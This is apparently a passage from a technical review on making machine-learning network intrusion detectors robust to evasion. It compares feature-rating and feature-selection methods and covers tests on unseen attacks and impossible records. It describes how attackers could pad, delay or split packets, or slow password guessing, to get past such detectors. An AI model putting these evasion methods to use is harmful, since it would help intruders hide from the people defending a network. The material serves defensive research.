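Zaro ran this search on up to 200 flows per attack family and seed. Under the smaller limit, it proved at least 99.8% of the flows safe for the random forest and practically all of them safe for XGBoost. Under the larger limit, it proved at least 98.8% safe for the random forest and at least 99.3% for XGBoost. Across all runs, the solver found 55 working evasions and left 49 cases undecided. A weak search therefore does not explain the tree models' high detection rates.

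Zaro suggests, but did not verify, that this may be because many of the trees' decisions use server responses and TCP flags, which the attacker in this test cannot change. That would match the linear example, where the server's reply keeps the score above zero even after the attacker has made every permitted change. It also fits the 99% evasion rate that Han and colleagues achieved for one botnet against Kitsune, most of whose features an attacker can change through timing. Training the trees on the 42 controllable features alone and repeating the exact search would test the explanation directly. If it is right, many more flows should become evadable.

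The available features alone cannot explain the difference, because all four models received the same 82. The neural networks could also have relied on the server's responses, but evidently gave the controllable features enough influence for large changes in them to cause misclassification. Keeping hard-to-change features in the dataset therefore does not guarantee that a model will rely on them when an attacker changes the others.

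The exact search also doesn't prove that the trees would withstand changes to real traffic. The proof covers only edits that leave the other 40 features fixed, but real delays also change the server's timing features, and splitting packets changes the flag counts. Testing whether these side effects help the attacker requires changing the packets and extracting the features again. The blind padding test did that and also found no evasion against a random forest, but it used much smaller changes. Apruzzese and Colajanni's botnet study, however, found random forests easy to evade.

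The random split between training and test data made the results somewhat too favourable, because flows from the same attack session can be nearly identical and the split puts some of them in both sets. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and tested on the rest, detection under the smaller limit was 98.5% for the random forest, 98.2% for XGBoost and 80.3% for the convolutional network. Zaro didn't run the transformer or the exact search on this split.

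### Attacks missing from the training data

An attacker who cannot disguise an attack the detector was trained on may be able to use one it wasn't. Zaro tested this by removing one attack family at a time from the training data, retraining the detectors, and measuring how much of that family they caught at the same false-positive rate. Nobody altered these flows to evade detection.

| Family missing from training | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
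|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Average over six families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

(The average also includes botnets and web attacks, for which there were only 221 and 32 test flows per seed.)

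XGBoost was as hard to evade as the random forest but caught only about half as much of the unfamiliar traffic. The models all recognised distributed floods, probably because ordinary floods remained in the training data. Results also varied with the random seed. The transformer detected 88.2% of the unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four.

Part of the problem is keeping false alarms low. XGBoost scored a random port-scan flow higher than a random benign flow about 95% of the time. But the most unusual 1% of benign flows scored higher still, and the threshold had to stay above most of those, so the detector caught fewer than 10% of the port scans. Two anomaly detectors that Zaro trained only on benign traffic did worse on average, catching 10.5% and 4.6% of the unseen attacks.

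On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the tree models caught more of the unfamiliar attacks, while the convolutional network improved only slightly. Across three seeds, the random forest detected an average of 83.3% of attacks from unseen families, XGBoost 71.0% and the convolutional network 28.5%. All three detected at least 96% of known attacks after changes up to the smaller limit.

How hard a feature is to change therefore depends on the attack. A password guesser may be unable to change how the login server replies to a wrong password, but a port scanner gets different replies without manipulating anything. A model that has learned only the replies to password guessing may be unable to use replies to detect a port scan.

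### Records that no traffic could produce

The evasion results from Sheatsley and colleagues and from Zaro depend on edited records that may not match any real traffic. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* acknowledges this problem with feature-space testing, which it calls a standard evaluation protocol, but argues that its small edits represent changes an attacker could plausibly make. Small edits can still make a record's values inconsistent, for example when a test lengthens a flow but leaves its byte rate unchanged.

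Zaro checked eight arithmetic identities, such as the rule that the byte rate equals the total bytes divided by the duration. Every unmodified test flow satisfied them. On average across the identities, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke a given one, depending on the attack and the limit on feature changes. The smallest limit let a typical feature change by only 18%.

Zaro then repeated most of the attacks and recomputed the dependent features after every step. The results barely changed, so the inconsistent records had not caused the attacks to succeed. With the larger limit and the attack that reads the model's scores, detection went from 18.7% to 20.7% for the convolutional network and from 66.7% to 65.6% for the transformer. Neither difference was statistically significant.

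*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a Brazilian-Portuguese study by Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026), also found that most edited records were inconsistent, but the result depended on which features the attack changed. They attacked a neural network trained on UNSW-NB15, using 4,788 denial-of-service records that it had originally detected. Seven of their eight consistency checks concern sizes and byte counts. For example, two fields that both record the total bytes must agree, and the mean packet size must lie between the minimum and the maximum. The eighth requires that a flow with no packets from the server has no server timings or sizes.

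The table gives the results at the largest budget, which let each feature change by up to 10% of its range in the training data. One attack changes the features in a single direction, and the other recalculates the direction at each of 30 steps.

| Features edited | Direction of change | Evasion rate | Successful evasions that broke a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | fixed | 61.4% | 2.0% |
| Timing | recalculated | 60.0% | 56.3% |
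| Size and volume | fixed | 72.4% | 98.7% |
| Size and volume | recalculated | 81.3% | all but one of 3,895 |
| Both | fixed | 60.8% | 98.5% |
| Both | recalculated | 80.8% | 99.8% |

Timing edits look more realistic here partly because only one check covers timing. None of the checks compares a flow's duration with the gaps between its packets, so a record can pass them all and still have impossible timing.

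Espindola and colleagues also changed the timing and length of packets in recorded traffic and extracted the features again. None of the resulting records failed a check, which is expected because the extractor calculated all the features from the same packets. They did not measure how many of these records evaded the detector, so the comparison doesn't show whether realistic changes are less effective at evasion.

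Consistency checks can reveal that a laboratory test has produced impossible records. On a live network, they would not stop an attacker who pads or delays packets, because the extractor automatically computes consistent features from the altered traffic. Since Zaro's attacks worked about equally well with the identities enforced, inconsistent records alone are not a good reason to dismiss a high evasion rate. Still, a record that satisfies all eight identities isn't guaranteed to match any possible series of packets, as Zaro points out, and even if it does, those packets might not carry out the attack.

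### Whether real intruders do this

There appears to be no public, documented case of an intruder shaping traffic specifically to get past a learned network detector. The closest evidence covers only attacks that use gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy describe work in which Apruzzese and others from industry and universities could not identify any real attacker who calculates gradients to fool a model. That work wasn't mainly about network detectors, but *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade intrusion detection.

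Reports of "real-world" attacks on machine learning also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed such cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on machine-learning systems. In some cases, academics attacked realistic or even live systems without malicious intent. Others assumed an attack that would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

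The lack of known cases is weak evidence that intruders don't evade learned detectors. A successful evasion raises no alert, and investigators who discover the intrusion some other way may not be able to tell why the traffic looked as it did. For example, an intruder might guess passwords slowly to avoid locking the account, and so evade a model that relies on speed without knowing the model exists.

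An attacker also doesn't need gradients when the model relies on features that are easy to change. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* considers simple, blind changes the most practical attacks because they require no access to the model. In the linear example, an attacker who doesn't know the weights could move both timing and size by one unit, lowering the score by 1.3 and evading detection at a cost of 1.5 instead of the optimal 1.2. The attacker must guess which direction looks benign, because moving both features the other way would raise the score from 1.2 to 2.5.

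## Scoring features by attacker control and selecting among them

A team can identify the features that are hard for an attacker to change by rating each feature using knowledge of network protocols, or by attacking its own detector and measuring which features change. The perturb-ability score, developed by elShehaby and Matrawy, takes the first approach. It runs from 0 for features an attacker can hardly change without ruining the attack to 1 for features an attacker can change freely.

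### The five parts of the score

The score combines five numbers, $P_1$ to $P_5$.

$P_1$ covers critical identifiers. It is 0 for protocol fields, addresses, port numbers, and fields that define what the connection does, such as the service, and 1 for all other features.

$P_2$ depends on $v$, the number of different values the feature can take:

$$P_2=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } v<2\\[2pt] 0.5+0.5\cdot\dfrac{v-2}{253} & \text{if } 2\le v\le 255\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } v>255\end{cases}$$

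A yes/no feature therefore gets 0.5. The upper limit comes from image recognition, where a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 255 and attackers have plenty of room to adjust it. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that the range matters, despite the objection that evasion needs only tiny changes. They say changes to an image have to be tiny so that people don't notice them, whereas changes to traffic can be much larger because they only have to leave the attack working.

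$P_3$ depends on $k$, the number of other features that correlate strongly with this one:

$$P_3=0.5+\frac{0.5}{2^k}.$$

Changing one feature also changes those correlated with it, which can make evasion harder. If two features move together, elShehaby and Matrawy put the chance that both changes push the model toward a benign classification at 50%, and they halve it for each further correlated feature. They keep $P_3$ above 0.5 because some attackers change traffic blindly, without considering how the model will respond. But correlation can also help an attacker. Delays shift most of Kitsune's 115 features at once, and Kitsune was the easiest detector to evade in several of the timing tests.

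$P_4$ measures the attacker's access to a feature. Forward features score 1. Backward features and counts across connections score 1 if they correlate strongly with one forward feature, 0.5 if they correlate with several, and 0 if they correlate with none.

$P_5$ is 0.5 for features that depend on the whole flow, such as a mean or standard deviation, and 1 for the rest. The total is the geometric mean,

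$$P=\sqrt[5]{P_1P_2P_3P_4P_5},$$

so a single 0 makes the whole score 0. Features that score exactly 0 are "low", those that score at least 0.87 are "high", and the rest are "medium".

| Feature | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $P_3$ | $P_4$ | $P_5$ | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination port | 0 | any | any | any | any | 0 | low |
| Maximum forward gap, three correlated features | 1 | 1 | 0.5625 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | high |
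| Mean forward packet size, three correlated features | 1 | 1 | 0.5625 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | medium |

The 0.87 cutoff is the fifth root of 0.5, which is the score of a feature with one part at 0.5 and the others at 1. Because $P_3$ always stays above 0.5, correlations can move a feature out of the high class only in combination with another deduction. For example, a forward mean scores 0.871 (high) with no correlated features and 0.82 (medium) with one.

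No feature can score between 0 and about 0.57, because four parts at 0.5 still give 0.57. The score therefore mainly separates features that an attacker supposedly can't change from those they can. It barely measures how much harder one changeable feature is to change than another, and it isn't in units of time or traffic, so it can't supply the costs $c_i$ in the linear model.

The limits of 2 and 255, the deductions of 0.5, the floor under $P_3$ and the cutoff of 0.87 are judgements by elShehaby and Matrawy, who give reasons for each and advise practitioners to adjust them. The correlations come from data, but elShehaby and Matrawy use the Pearson coefficient, which measures only how closely two features follow a straight line. Packet rate is packet count divided by duration, yet it may have only a weak straight-line relationship with either. Two features can also correlate across a dataset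 without one affecting the other. If web browsing has small requests and large replies while file uploads have the opposite, request and reply sizes will correlate, but a client that pads its request still gets the same reply.

### Where the ratings depend on the attacker

The score puts 18 of the 47 features in UNSW-NB15 in the high class, 4 in the medium class and 25 in the low class. In the improved CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, 31 of the 88 features are high, 19 are medium and 38 are low. Duration scores high, bytes per second scores medium, and the destination address and service score low.

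Some of these ratings are questionable. An attacker can lower a flow's byte rate by slowing the flow, so the medium rating for bytes per second is little assurance that the feature is hard to change. The rule for $P_1$ also covers port numbers in general, although a client can usually pick its source port and malware can use any destination port its operator chooses.

A less obvious problem is that an attacker can lower counts across connections by slowing down. One feature in UNSW-NB15 counts how many of the last 100 connections share a source address and service. Suppose a laptop guessing passwords makes 20 of those connections and other machines make 80. If the laptop halves its pace, it makes 10 connections for every 80 from the others, and its count falls to about 11. The rule for $P_4$ scores such a count 0 unless it correlates with a forward feature, but slowing down lowers the count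 whether or not the dataset shows that correlation.

### Dropping and masking features

elShehaby and Matrawy use the score in three ways. The simplest is to drop the high-scoring features, and optionally the medium ones, before training. The second is to mask them during both training and use, which means replacing every value with a neutral one such as the feature's average in the training data. The third is to mask them only in use, so that a detector already in service needs no retraining.

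Masking features during both training and use gives the model the same information as dropping them, because an input that never changes can't help distinguish attacks from benign traffic. Unlike dropping them, masking keeps the number of inputs the same, so the rest of the system can stay as it is.

elShehaby and Matrawy tested all three methods with a plain neural network, a support vector machine, a random forest and a convolutional network. The table gives the range of F1 scores across these models when only low-scoring features remain. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks detected, and it is 1 when both are perfect.

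| Treatment of medium and high features | UNSW-NB15 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (improved) | Malware captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.954–0.961 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.985–1.000 |
| Dropped | 0.954–0.959 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.989–1.000 |
| Masked in training and use | 0.954–0.959 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.984–1.000 |
| Masked in use only | 0.941–0.953 | 0.975–0.990 | 0.442–0.980 |

Dropping more than 40% of the features hardly changed F1, although shortcuts in the datasets may partly explain this. In the first two datasets, the remaining features included the region of the destination address and the application associated with the destination port.

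Masking features only when the detector was in use was less reliable. On the malware captures, the support vector machine's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.44, and its detection rate fell from 99.7% to 30.6%. The linear example from the previous section suggests why. The attack there scored 1.2, and the model's weights were 0.8 for timing and 0.5 for size. If the attack's timing and size are each one unit above average, replacing both with the average lowers the score by 1.3, to −0.1. The mask then makes the same change an attacker would make to evade the detector, so the model misses the attack even though the attacker did not disguise it.

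elShehaby and Matrawy raised the support vector machine's F1 to 0.82 for malicious traffic by adjusting its masking values, class weights and alert threshold, among other things. That recovers much of the loss, but a team that has to tune a detector again might do better to retrain it.

### Why an evasion rate of zero doesn't validate the ratings

For the evasion tests on UNSW-NB15, elShehaby and Matrawy used code published by Alhussien and colleagues. The code changes feature values within limits meant to keep records realistic, for example by fixing some features and preserving relationships between others. One attack queries a tree-based model to estimate which changes would help evade it. The other has full access to a neural network and searches for the smallest change that makes it misclassify the record.

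| Defence | Evasion, query-based attack | Evasion, full-access attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.79% | 59.70% |
| Adversarial training | 0.81% | 3.89% |
| Masking in use only | 0% | 0% |

Adversarial training adds altered attacks, correctly labeled, to the training data. Generating 12,666 of them took 40 minutes with the query-based attack and 44 minutes with the other attack. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that the resulting model resists mainly the kinds of attack it was trained on, whereas masking takes almost no time and doesn't depend on the attack. Here, unlike on the malware captures, F1 also stayed above 0.99 when features were masked only while the detector was in use and not during training.

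The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. Let $m(x)$ be a record after masking and $f$ the model. If an attack changes a record from $x$ to $x'$ by moving only masked features, then

$$m(x')=m(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(m(x'))=f(m(x)).$$

Because the model receives the same input before and after the attack, it must give the same answer, so the evasion rate is 0 however large the changes are. The rate would also be 0 if a team masked features at random and then limited the attack to those features. Masking only the high-scoring features stopped all 4,533 altered records in each test, as one would expect if the attack code could change only features that the score also rates as high.

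Evasion also fell to 0% with all three methods in the padding test on real traffic, where it had reached 39% for one model. Padding mostly changes features that the defences had removed. These results confirm that an attacker gains nothing by changing a feature the model doesn't use. They don't test whether the attacker could change the remaining features, which is what the ratings are meant to measure.

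To check that claim, a tester would have to try to change the low-scoring features in real traffic. They could, for example, send extra packets that the server acknowledges, request something with a longer reply, spread an attack over more source machines, or send it from a different operating system. If a supposedly fixed feature changes and the attack still works, the feature's rating is wrong.

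elShehaby and Matrawy's lists of the features that published attacks could affect give the ratings some outside support, because most of those features had high scores. But the lists cover only attacks on detectors that still use size and timing. An attacker facing a detector without those features would have a reason to try something else.

### Adversarial feature selection

The alternative to rating features is to choose the set that makes a simulated attack hardest. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, select $m$ features by solving

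$$\max_{\theta}\;G(\theta)+\lambda S(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\theta_i=m,$$

where $\theta_i$ is 1 for a selected feature and 0 for the rest. $G$ is the model's accuracy on unmodified data, and $S$ is the average smallest change that gets an attack past the model. Ordinary feature selection maximises $G$ alone. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much security counts.

Trying every combination would take too long, so the method builds the set one feature at a time:

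1. Start with no features.
2. For each unused feature, train a model with that feature added and estimate $G$ and $S$ by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.
3. Divide $\lambda$ by the largest $S$ among these candidates, so that the scale of $S$ doesn't affect the choice.
4. Keep the feature with the highest total, and repeat until there are $m$.

A backward version starts with all the features and removes one at a time.

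Suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and two candidate features remain. Adding the first gives 97% accuracy and an average evasion distance of 2, and adding the second gives 96% and 4. Dividing $\lambda$ by the larger distance, 4, gives a weight of 0.125, so the totals are $0.97+0.25=1.22$ and $0.96+0.5=1.46$. This method therefore picks the second feature, although ordinary selection would pick the first. It would still pick the second if that feature's accuracy were nearly 25 percentage points lower than the first's. To limit such losses, Zhang, Chan and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trial, taking the highest value that lowered the detection rate by no more than 1% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

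The experiments used email and PDF files, not network traffic. The spam filter was a linear model with up to 500 words as features, and the attacker could change up to 20 words. Without an attack, ordinary and adversarial selection performed about equally well. Under attack, adversarial selection always gave a significantly higher detection rate, whether the attacker knew the model or had only a substitute trained on 500 emails. But even the attacker with the substitute could evade the filter almost every time by changing 20 words.

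The PDF test is closer to network traffic because the attacker could only add content to a malicious file; removing any might break it. Each of the 114 features counted one keyword. Adversarial selection again did better in most cases, but the results varied more, and few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the model. The method mainly chose features with higher values in malicious files than in legitimate ones, which an attacker who can only add keywords can't lower.

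For the same reason, a forward byte total is a safer feature when attacks have high totals than when they have low ones. Zhang, Chan and colleagues suggest using this preference as a quick filter that needs no simulated attacks.

Such a shortcut would save a lot of computation, because choosing 20 of 88 features with the full method means training $88+87+\dots+69=1{,}570$ sets of models and simulating attacks on each. The full method also finds the smallest evasion by following the slope of the model's score, which doesn't work for decision trees because their scores change in jumps. For small enough tree models, the exact search from the previous section could probably supply $S$ instead.

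### Why ordinary selection can make evasion easier

Ordinary feature selection removes redundant features because they add little accuracy. Zhang, Chan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which removing them made evasion easier, because an attacker had fewer features to change.

Suppose ten words in an email each add 0.2 to its spam score and other evidence subtracts 1, for a total of 1. The spammer has to disguise five of the words to bring the score to zero. If the ten words usually appear together, ordinary feature selection might keep two and give each a weight of 1. The email still scores 1, but the spammer now has to disguise only one word to bring the score to zero.

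This doesn't carry over directly to traffic. A word is either present or absent, so each change can lower the score only by a fixed amount. An attacker can change a packet-size feature by much more, and padding packets changes their mean, total and maximum size together. Ten redundant size features may therefore be no harder to evade than two. Redundancy helps only if the attacker has to do separate work to change each feature.

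Zhang, Chan and colleagues also tested a common shortcut for judging linear models: checking how evenly the weights are spread across the features. They trained 200 linear models and found almost no correlation between evenness and the smallest change needed to evade the model. This fits the example in the previous section, where the model with equal weights was the easiest to evade.

McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, found the reverse of the spam result: adding features generally made their detector easier to fool. Both findings can be right, because the two tests limit the attacker differently. In the spam test, the attacker can make only a certain number of changes. McCarthy and colleagues let the attacker change every feature at once by up to $\varepsilon$. Against a linear model,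 this lowers the score by up to

$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|,$$

so each extra feature with a non-zero weight gives the attacker a little more to work with if the other weights stay the same. Neither limit describes padding or delay, which move a few groups of features by different amounts. A team that wants to know whether fewer features would help its own detector therefore needs a test based on changes to traffic.

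### Adversarial feature reduction

Han and colleagues based their selection method on such a test. They ran their attack on the six sets of recorded traffic and compared each feature before and after the changes. The attack aims for a benign-looking target value $a_j$ for feature $j$. If the feature starts at $f_j$ and ends at $\hat f_j$, the share of the distance it has covered is

$$r_j=1-\frac{|\hat f_j-a_j|}{|f_j-a_j|}.$$

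The method subtracts $r_j$ from the feature's robustness score if the changed packet evades the detector, and adds $1-r_j$ otherwise. The average over all packets lies between −1 and 1, and low values indicate features that changed easily when the attack worked.

Suppose a mean gap starts at 0.1 seconds, has a target of 1.1 and ends at 0.9, covering 80% of the distance. A mean packet size that goes from 100 to 120 bytes with a target of 200 covers 20%. If one packet with these changes evades detection and another doesn't, the gap scores $(-0.8+0.2)/2=-0.3$ and the packet size scores $(-0.2+0.8)/2=0.3$. The method would remove the gap first.

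Han and colleagues removed the 23 of Kitsune's 115 features with the lowest robustness scores. This cut evasion by more than 50% in most cases and changed F1 by no more than 5%. Ordinary feature selection that kept the same number of features helped in some cases, and adversarial training had a limited and unstable effect.

The weak result for adversarial training contrasts with the drop to 0.81% and 3.89% in elShehaby and Matrawy's test, where the same program produced the training and test attacks by editing feature values. Han and colleagues also trained on altered feature values, but their attack then searched for changes to the traffic. They suggest that training made benign-looking targets harder to find but didn't stop the attack from exploiting features that were easy to change.

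They also suggest why Kitsune is fragile. Kitsune divides its features into groups and gives each group its own autoencoder. The 10% of features that the attack exploited most were spread over more than half of the groups, so an attacker who changed about a dozen features could influence most of the autoencoders.

The robustness score penalises every feature that changed when a packet evaded detection, even if the model hardly used it. Zhang, Chan and colleagues' $S$ takes account of how the model decides but, in their tests, gives every permitted feature change the same cost. The linear example needed both the weight $w_i$ and the cost $c_i$. A team could combine them by using costs from traffic tests in the distance that defines $S$.

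Removing the worst 20% of individual features can also leave closely related ones in place. If a team removes Kitsune's packet rate for one time window, an attacker who delays packets will still change the rates for the other windows. The team has to repeat the attack after each removal to find out how much of the improvement remains.

### McCarthy and colleagues' feature elimination

McCarthy and colleagues trained a model to separate distributed floods from benign traffic in CIC-IDS2017, attacked it by altering the flood records, removed the feature that had changed most, and retrained. They repeated this cycle, attacking each retrained model. The original model classified unmodified records almost perfectly, but its accuracy under attack was 58.57%. Removing features raised this to 78.63% without reducing accuracy on unmodified records. When the attack could change each feature by up to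 5% of its range, reducing the set to about 50 features cancelled the attack's effect. At 10%, the set had to be reduced to about 20 features, and at 15%, reducing it to 20 was not enough.

The attack they used, the fast gradient sign method, makes the order of removal hard to interpret. In its standard form, it adds or subtracts the same $\varepsilon$ for every feature that affects the score, so features move by different amounts mainly because some reach the end of their range or don't affect the score. The features that moved the most are therefore not necessarily easy for an attacker to change, or even important to the model.

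The attack could also change any feature. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that the destination address and port have to stay the same for an attack to reach its target, but they left such limits to later work. *Methods for Improving Robustness against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (McCarthy, 2023) presents a method of generating test records under constraints meant to keep the attack functional.

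A separate experiment in the 2021 paper shows how much the missing restrictions matter. McCarthy and colleagues ranked features by importance and recommended the top 20 as a compromise between ordinary accuracy, about 85%, and accuracy under attack. Eleven of these 20 describe the size, number or rate of forward packets or the gaps between packets, the kind of features elShehaby and Matrawy advise designers to be most careful with. A test that lets the attacker change every feature equally does not distinguish features that are easy to change from those that are impossible to change.

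The same experiment shows that accuracy under attack can be misleading. With fewer than five features, the model was wrong about 40% of the time, and the attack sometimes made it more accurate. The attack is designed to reverse the model's predictions, so it can correct those that were wrong. The evasion rate avoids this problem because it counts only attacks that the detector caught before they were changed.

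### Published lists disagree

Every method described so far, except McCarthy and colleagues', depends on an assumption about what the attacker can change. Published assumptions differ, and the table compares three of them. The first column gives elShehaby and Matrawy's count of how many of six groups of published attacks could affect each feature. The second column comes from Zaro's test with 42 controllable features, and the third comes from the studies of universal perturbations.

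| Feature | Published attacks that could affect it | Zaro | Universal perturbations | How an attacker might change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward packet count | 4 of 6 | fixed | changeable | send extra packets that the server acknowledges |
| Backward byte total | 5 of 6 in UNSW-NB15, none in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | fixed | changeable | make a different request, or run the server |
| TCP flag counts | 3 of 6 | fixed | unchanged | split packets or send more of them |
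| Sender's time-to-live | 1 of 6 | not in the data | unchanged | choose the starting value beforehand |
| Sender's initial window | none | fixed | unchanged | choose the operating system beforehand |

How much control attackers have over reply features is still unsettled. elShehaby and Matrawy list the server's byte total as a feature that padding could affect in UNSW-NB15 but not in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, although the padding is the same and the feature measures nearly the same quantity in both datasets. Padding a request doesn't normally change the reply, so the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 list seems more accurate.

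elShehaby and Matrawy also treat flag counts inconsistently. They include them for an attack that repeats requests but leave them out for one that duplicates and fragments packets. Both attacks send more packets, which should raise the ACK count.

Similar totals can hide these differences. The score rates 50 of the 88 features in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (57%) as medium or high, and Zaro treats 51% of a similar set as controllable.

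Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the attacker, such as whether they control the sending machine's settings. Some lists also include features that change as a side effect, while others include only those the attacker sets directly. A team therefore can't safely copy a list of fixed features without knowing which attacker it applies to.

### A selection procedure

The following procedure uses ratings to decide what to test and measurements to decide what to keep.

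1. **Describe each attacker separately.** For each type of attack, write down which machines the attacker runs, whether the attacker also runs the server, and what the attack has to achieve. Record how much delay or extra traffic it can tolerate.

2. **Rate every feature for each attacker.** Mark whether the attacker can set it directly, move it as a side effect, influence it through the victim's reply, or not change it at all. Rate increases and decreases separately. The perturb-ability score is a useful first draft, but a single score per feature can't cover cases like these:

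| Feature | Password guessing on a company server | Malware contacting its operator's server |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forward packet size | can raise by padding, if the server accepts it | can raise or lower |
| Mean gap | can raise, at a cost per guess | can raise at little cost |
| Size of the reply | depends on how the server answers a wrong password | can raise or lower |
| Destination port | fixed by the login service | can choose beforehand |
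| Recent connections from one source | can lower by slowing down or using more machines | can lower by connecting less often |

3. **Group features that move together.** Put the mean, total and maximum forward packet size in one group, and the same packet rate over different time windows in another. Consider whole groups for removal, so that a detector doesn't lose one feature and keep a near copy.

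4. **Check the ratings with real traffic.** On an isolated test network, pad, delay, split and add packets within the limits from the first step, and confirm that the attack still achieves its purpose. Extract the features again and record how far each one moved compared with the usual difference between attack and benign traffic. Pay particular attention to features with a rating of "fixed", because an error there can undo the whole selection. Correct the ratings wherever the measurements contradict them.

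5. **Train several candidate detectors.** Use one with all the features, one without those the attacker sets directly, and one that also leaves out side effects and features the attacker can influence through replies. If the third set is still large, try adversarial selection within it. Set every detector's threshold to the same false-positive rate, and compare detection separately for each attack type, on later traffic as well as on a random split. If retraining isn't possible, test masking in use only on unmodified attacks before relying on it.

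6. **Attack each candidate again.** Let the simulated attacker know the new feature set and choose changes to suit it. Include changes that move the features still in the model. If the evasion rate is exactly zero, check whether the model's input changed at all. If it didn't, the test hasn't measured the detector's robustness.

7. **Choose the hardest detector to evade within an agreed loss of detection.** Zhang, Chan and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 1%, but the right limit depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. Keep the ratings and measurements with the detector, and repeat the traffic tests when the extractor, the network or the assumed attacker changes.

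## What removing controllable features costs and what the remaining features can hide

Removing a feature that attackers can change protects the detector against attacks disguised by changing it, but also discards evidence that helps catch attackers who leave it alone. Published tests differ widely in how much this reduces detection, and the features left in the data explain part of the difference.

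### Botnet detectors without size and duration

Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, measured how much performance botnet detectors lose when controllable features are removed. They tested a random forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour model, which labels a flow according to the most similar training flows. Small increases in a flow's duration, bytes and packets cut detection to about a third of its original rate. Retraining without those features ended the evasion, but performance on undisguised traffic fell well below what they considered acceptable. They note that removing only the less influential features would reduce performance less but would leave some evasions working.

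The same group ran a wider test on 145 detectors, using botnet traffic from four datasets. The simulated attacker tried 135 combinations of changes, ranging from one extra byte to two extra minutes, 100 extra packets and an extra kilobyte in each direction. The defence removed four features from the detectors' input, namely duration, bytes sent, bytes received and total packets.

| Dataset | Detected, all features | Disguised attacks detected, all features | Detected after removal | False share of alerts, before → after | Break-even share |
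|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | 95.6% | 37.2% | 79.9% | 4% → 19% | 27% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 99.3% | 65.6% | 59.6% | 0.1% → 22% | none |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 99.9% | 56.4% | 94.2% | 0.1% → 19% | 13% |
| UNB-CA Botnet | 99.1% | 58.8% | 80.8% | 1% → 36% | 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of attacks that would have to be disguised before removal catches more attacks overall. If $D$ is the detection rate with all features, $D_a$ the rate on disguised attacks and $D_r$ the rate after removal, the break-even share is

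$$q=\frac{D-D_r}{D-D_a}.$$

On CIC-IDS2017, removing the controllable features reduced detection more than the evasion attack did, so keeping them would be better even if every attacker disguised their traffic. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, removing them improves overall detection once about one attack in eight is disguised. Some networks may not see even that share of disguised attacks, since there is no documented case of an intruder shaping traffic to evade a learned detector.

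The break-even share also leaves out false alarms, which matter more on a live network because attacks are rarer there. For the random forest on CTU-13, removing the controllable features raised the share of alerts that were false from about 2% to 15%. If attacks were ten times rarer and each version's error rates stayed the same, removing the features would raise that share from 19% to 64%.

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the controllable features removed, the random forest on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 still detected more than 99.9% of attacks, and 3.5% of its alerts were false. The nearest-neighbour model detected 90%, and 24% of its alerts were false. On CIC-IDS2017, one tree-based model detected only 59% of attacks but raised no false alarms, while the nearest-neighbour model detected 96%, and 72% of its alerts were false. Such models can be compared fairly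 only at the same false-positive rate.

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2020), in *AppCon*, expect detection performance to fall most when the removed features matter most to the model's decisions. In the linear model, a large weight on an easily changed feature makes evasion easier, but it often also means that the feature helps separate undisguised attacks from benign traffic. Removing the features that attackers can best exploit can therefore also weaken detection the most.

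elShehaby and Matrawy, by contrast, dropped more than 40% of the features and saw almost no change in F1. They started with more features than a basic flow record contains, including many about the server's replies, so their models had other evidence to fall back on.

### Attacks that show mainly in volume and timing

Floods, scans and password guessing consist largely of actions that are harmless when done once. Without volume and timing features, a detector may be unable to distinguish these attacks from ordinary use.

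Suppose a company's login server handles 12,000 benign login attempts a day, of which 480 fail because someone mistyped a password. An attacker tries 60 passwords, all wrong, and the server sends the same reply to each one as it does to a typing error. If the other remaining features also match, the model can't distinguish the attacker's failures from the benign ones.

Flagging every failure catches all 60 guesses but also raises 480 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 4%. If the company accepts only 1%, the detector can flag only one benign failure in four, so it catches only about one guess in four. No choice of model or amount of training data can improve this. The number of failures from one machine in a short time distinguishes the attacker from the users. A detector that keeps counts across connections can still use that number, but one that processes each flow separately can't.

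Some floods are even harder to recognise from single flows. A flood of page requests can consist of requests that any customer might send, with the usual flags and replies, and the harm comes from their number. A flood that opens connections without completing them is easier to recognise because it leaves an unusual pattern of flags.

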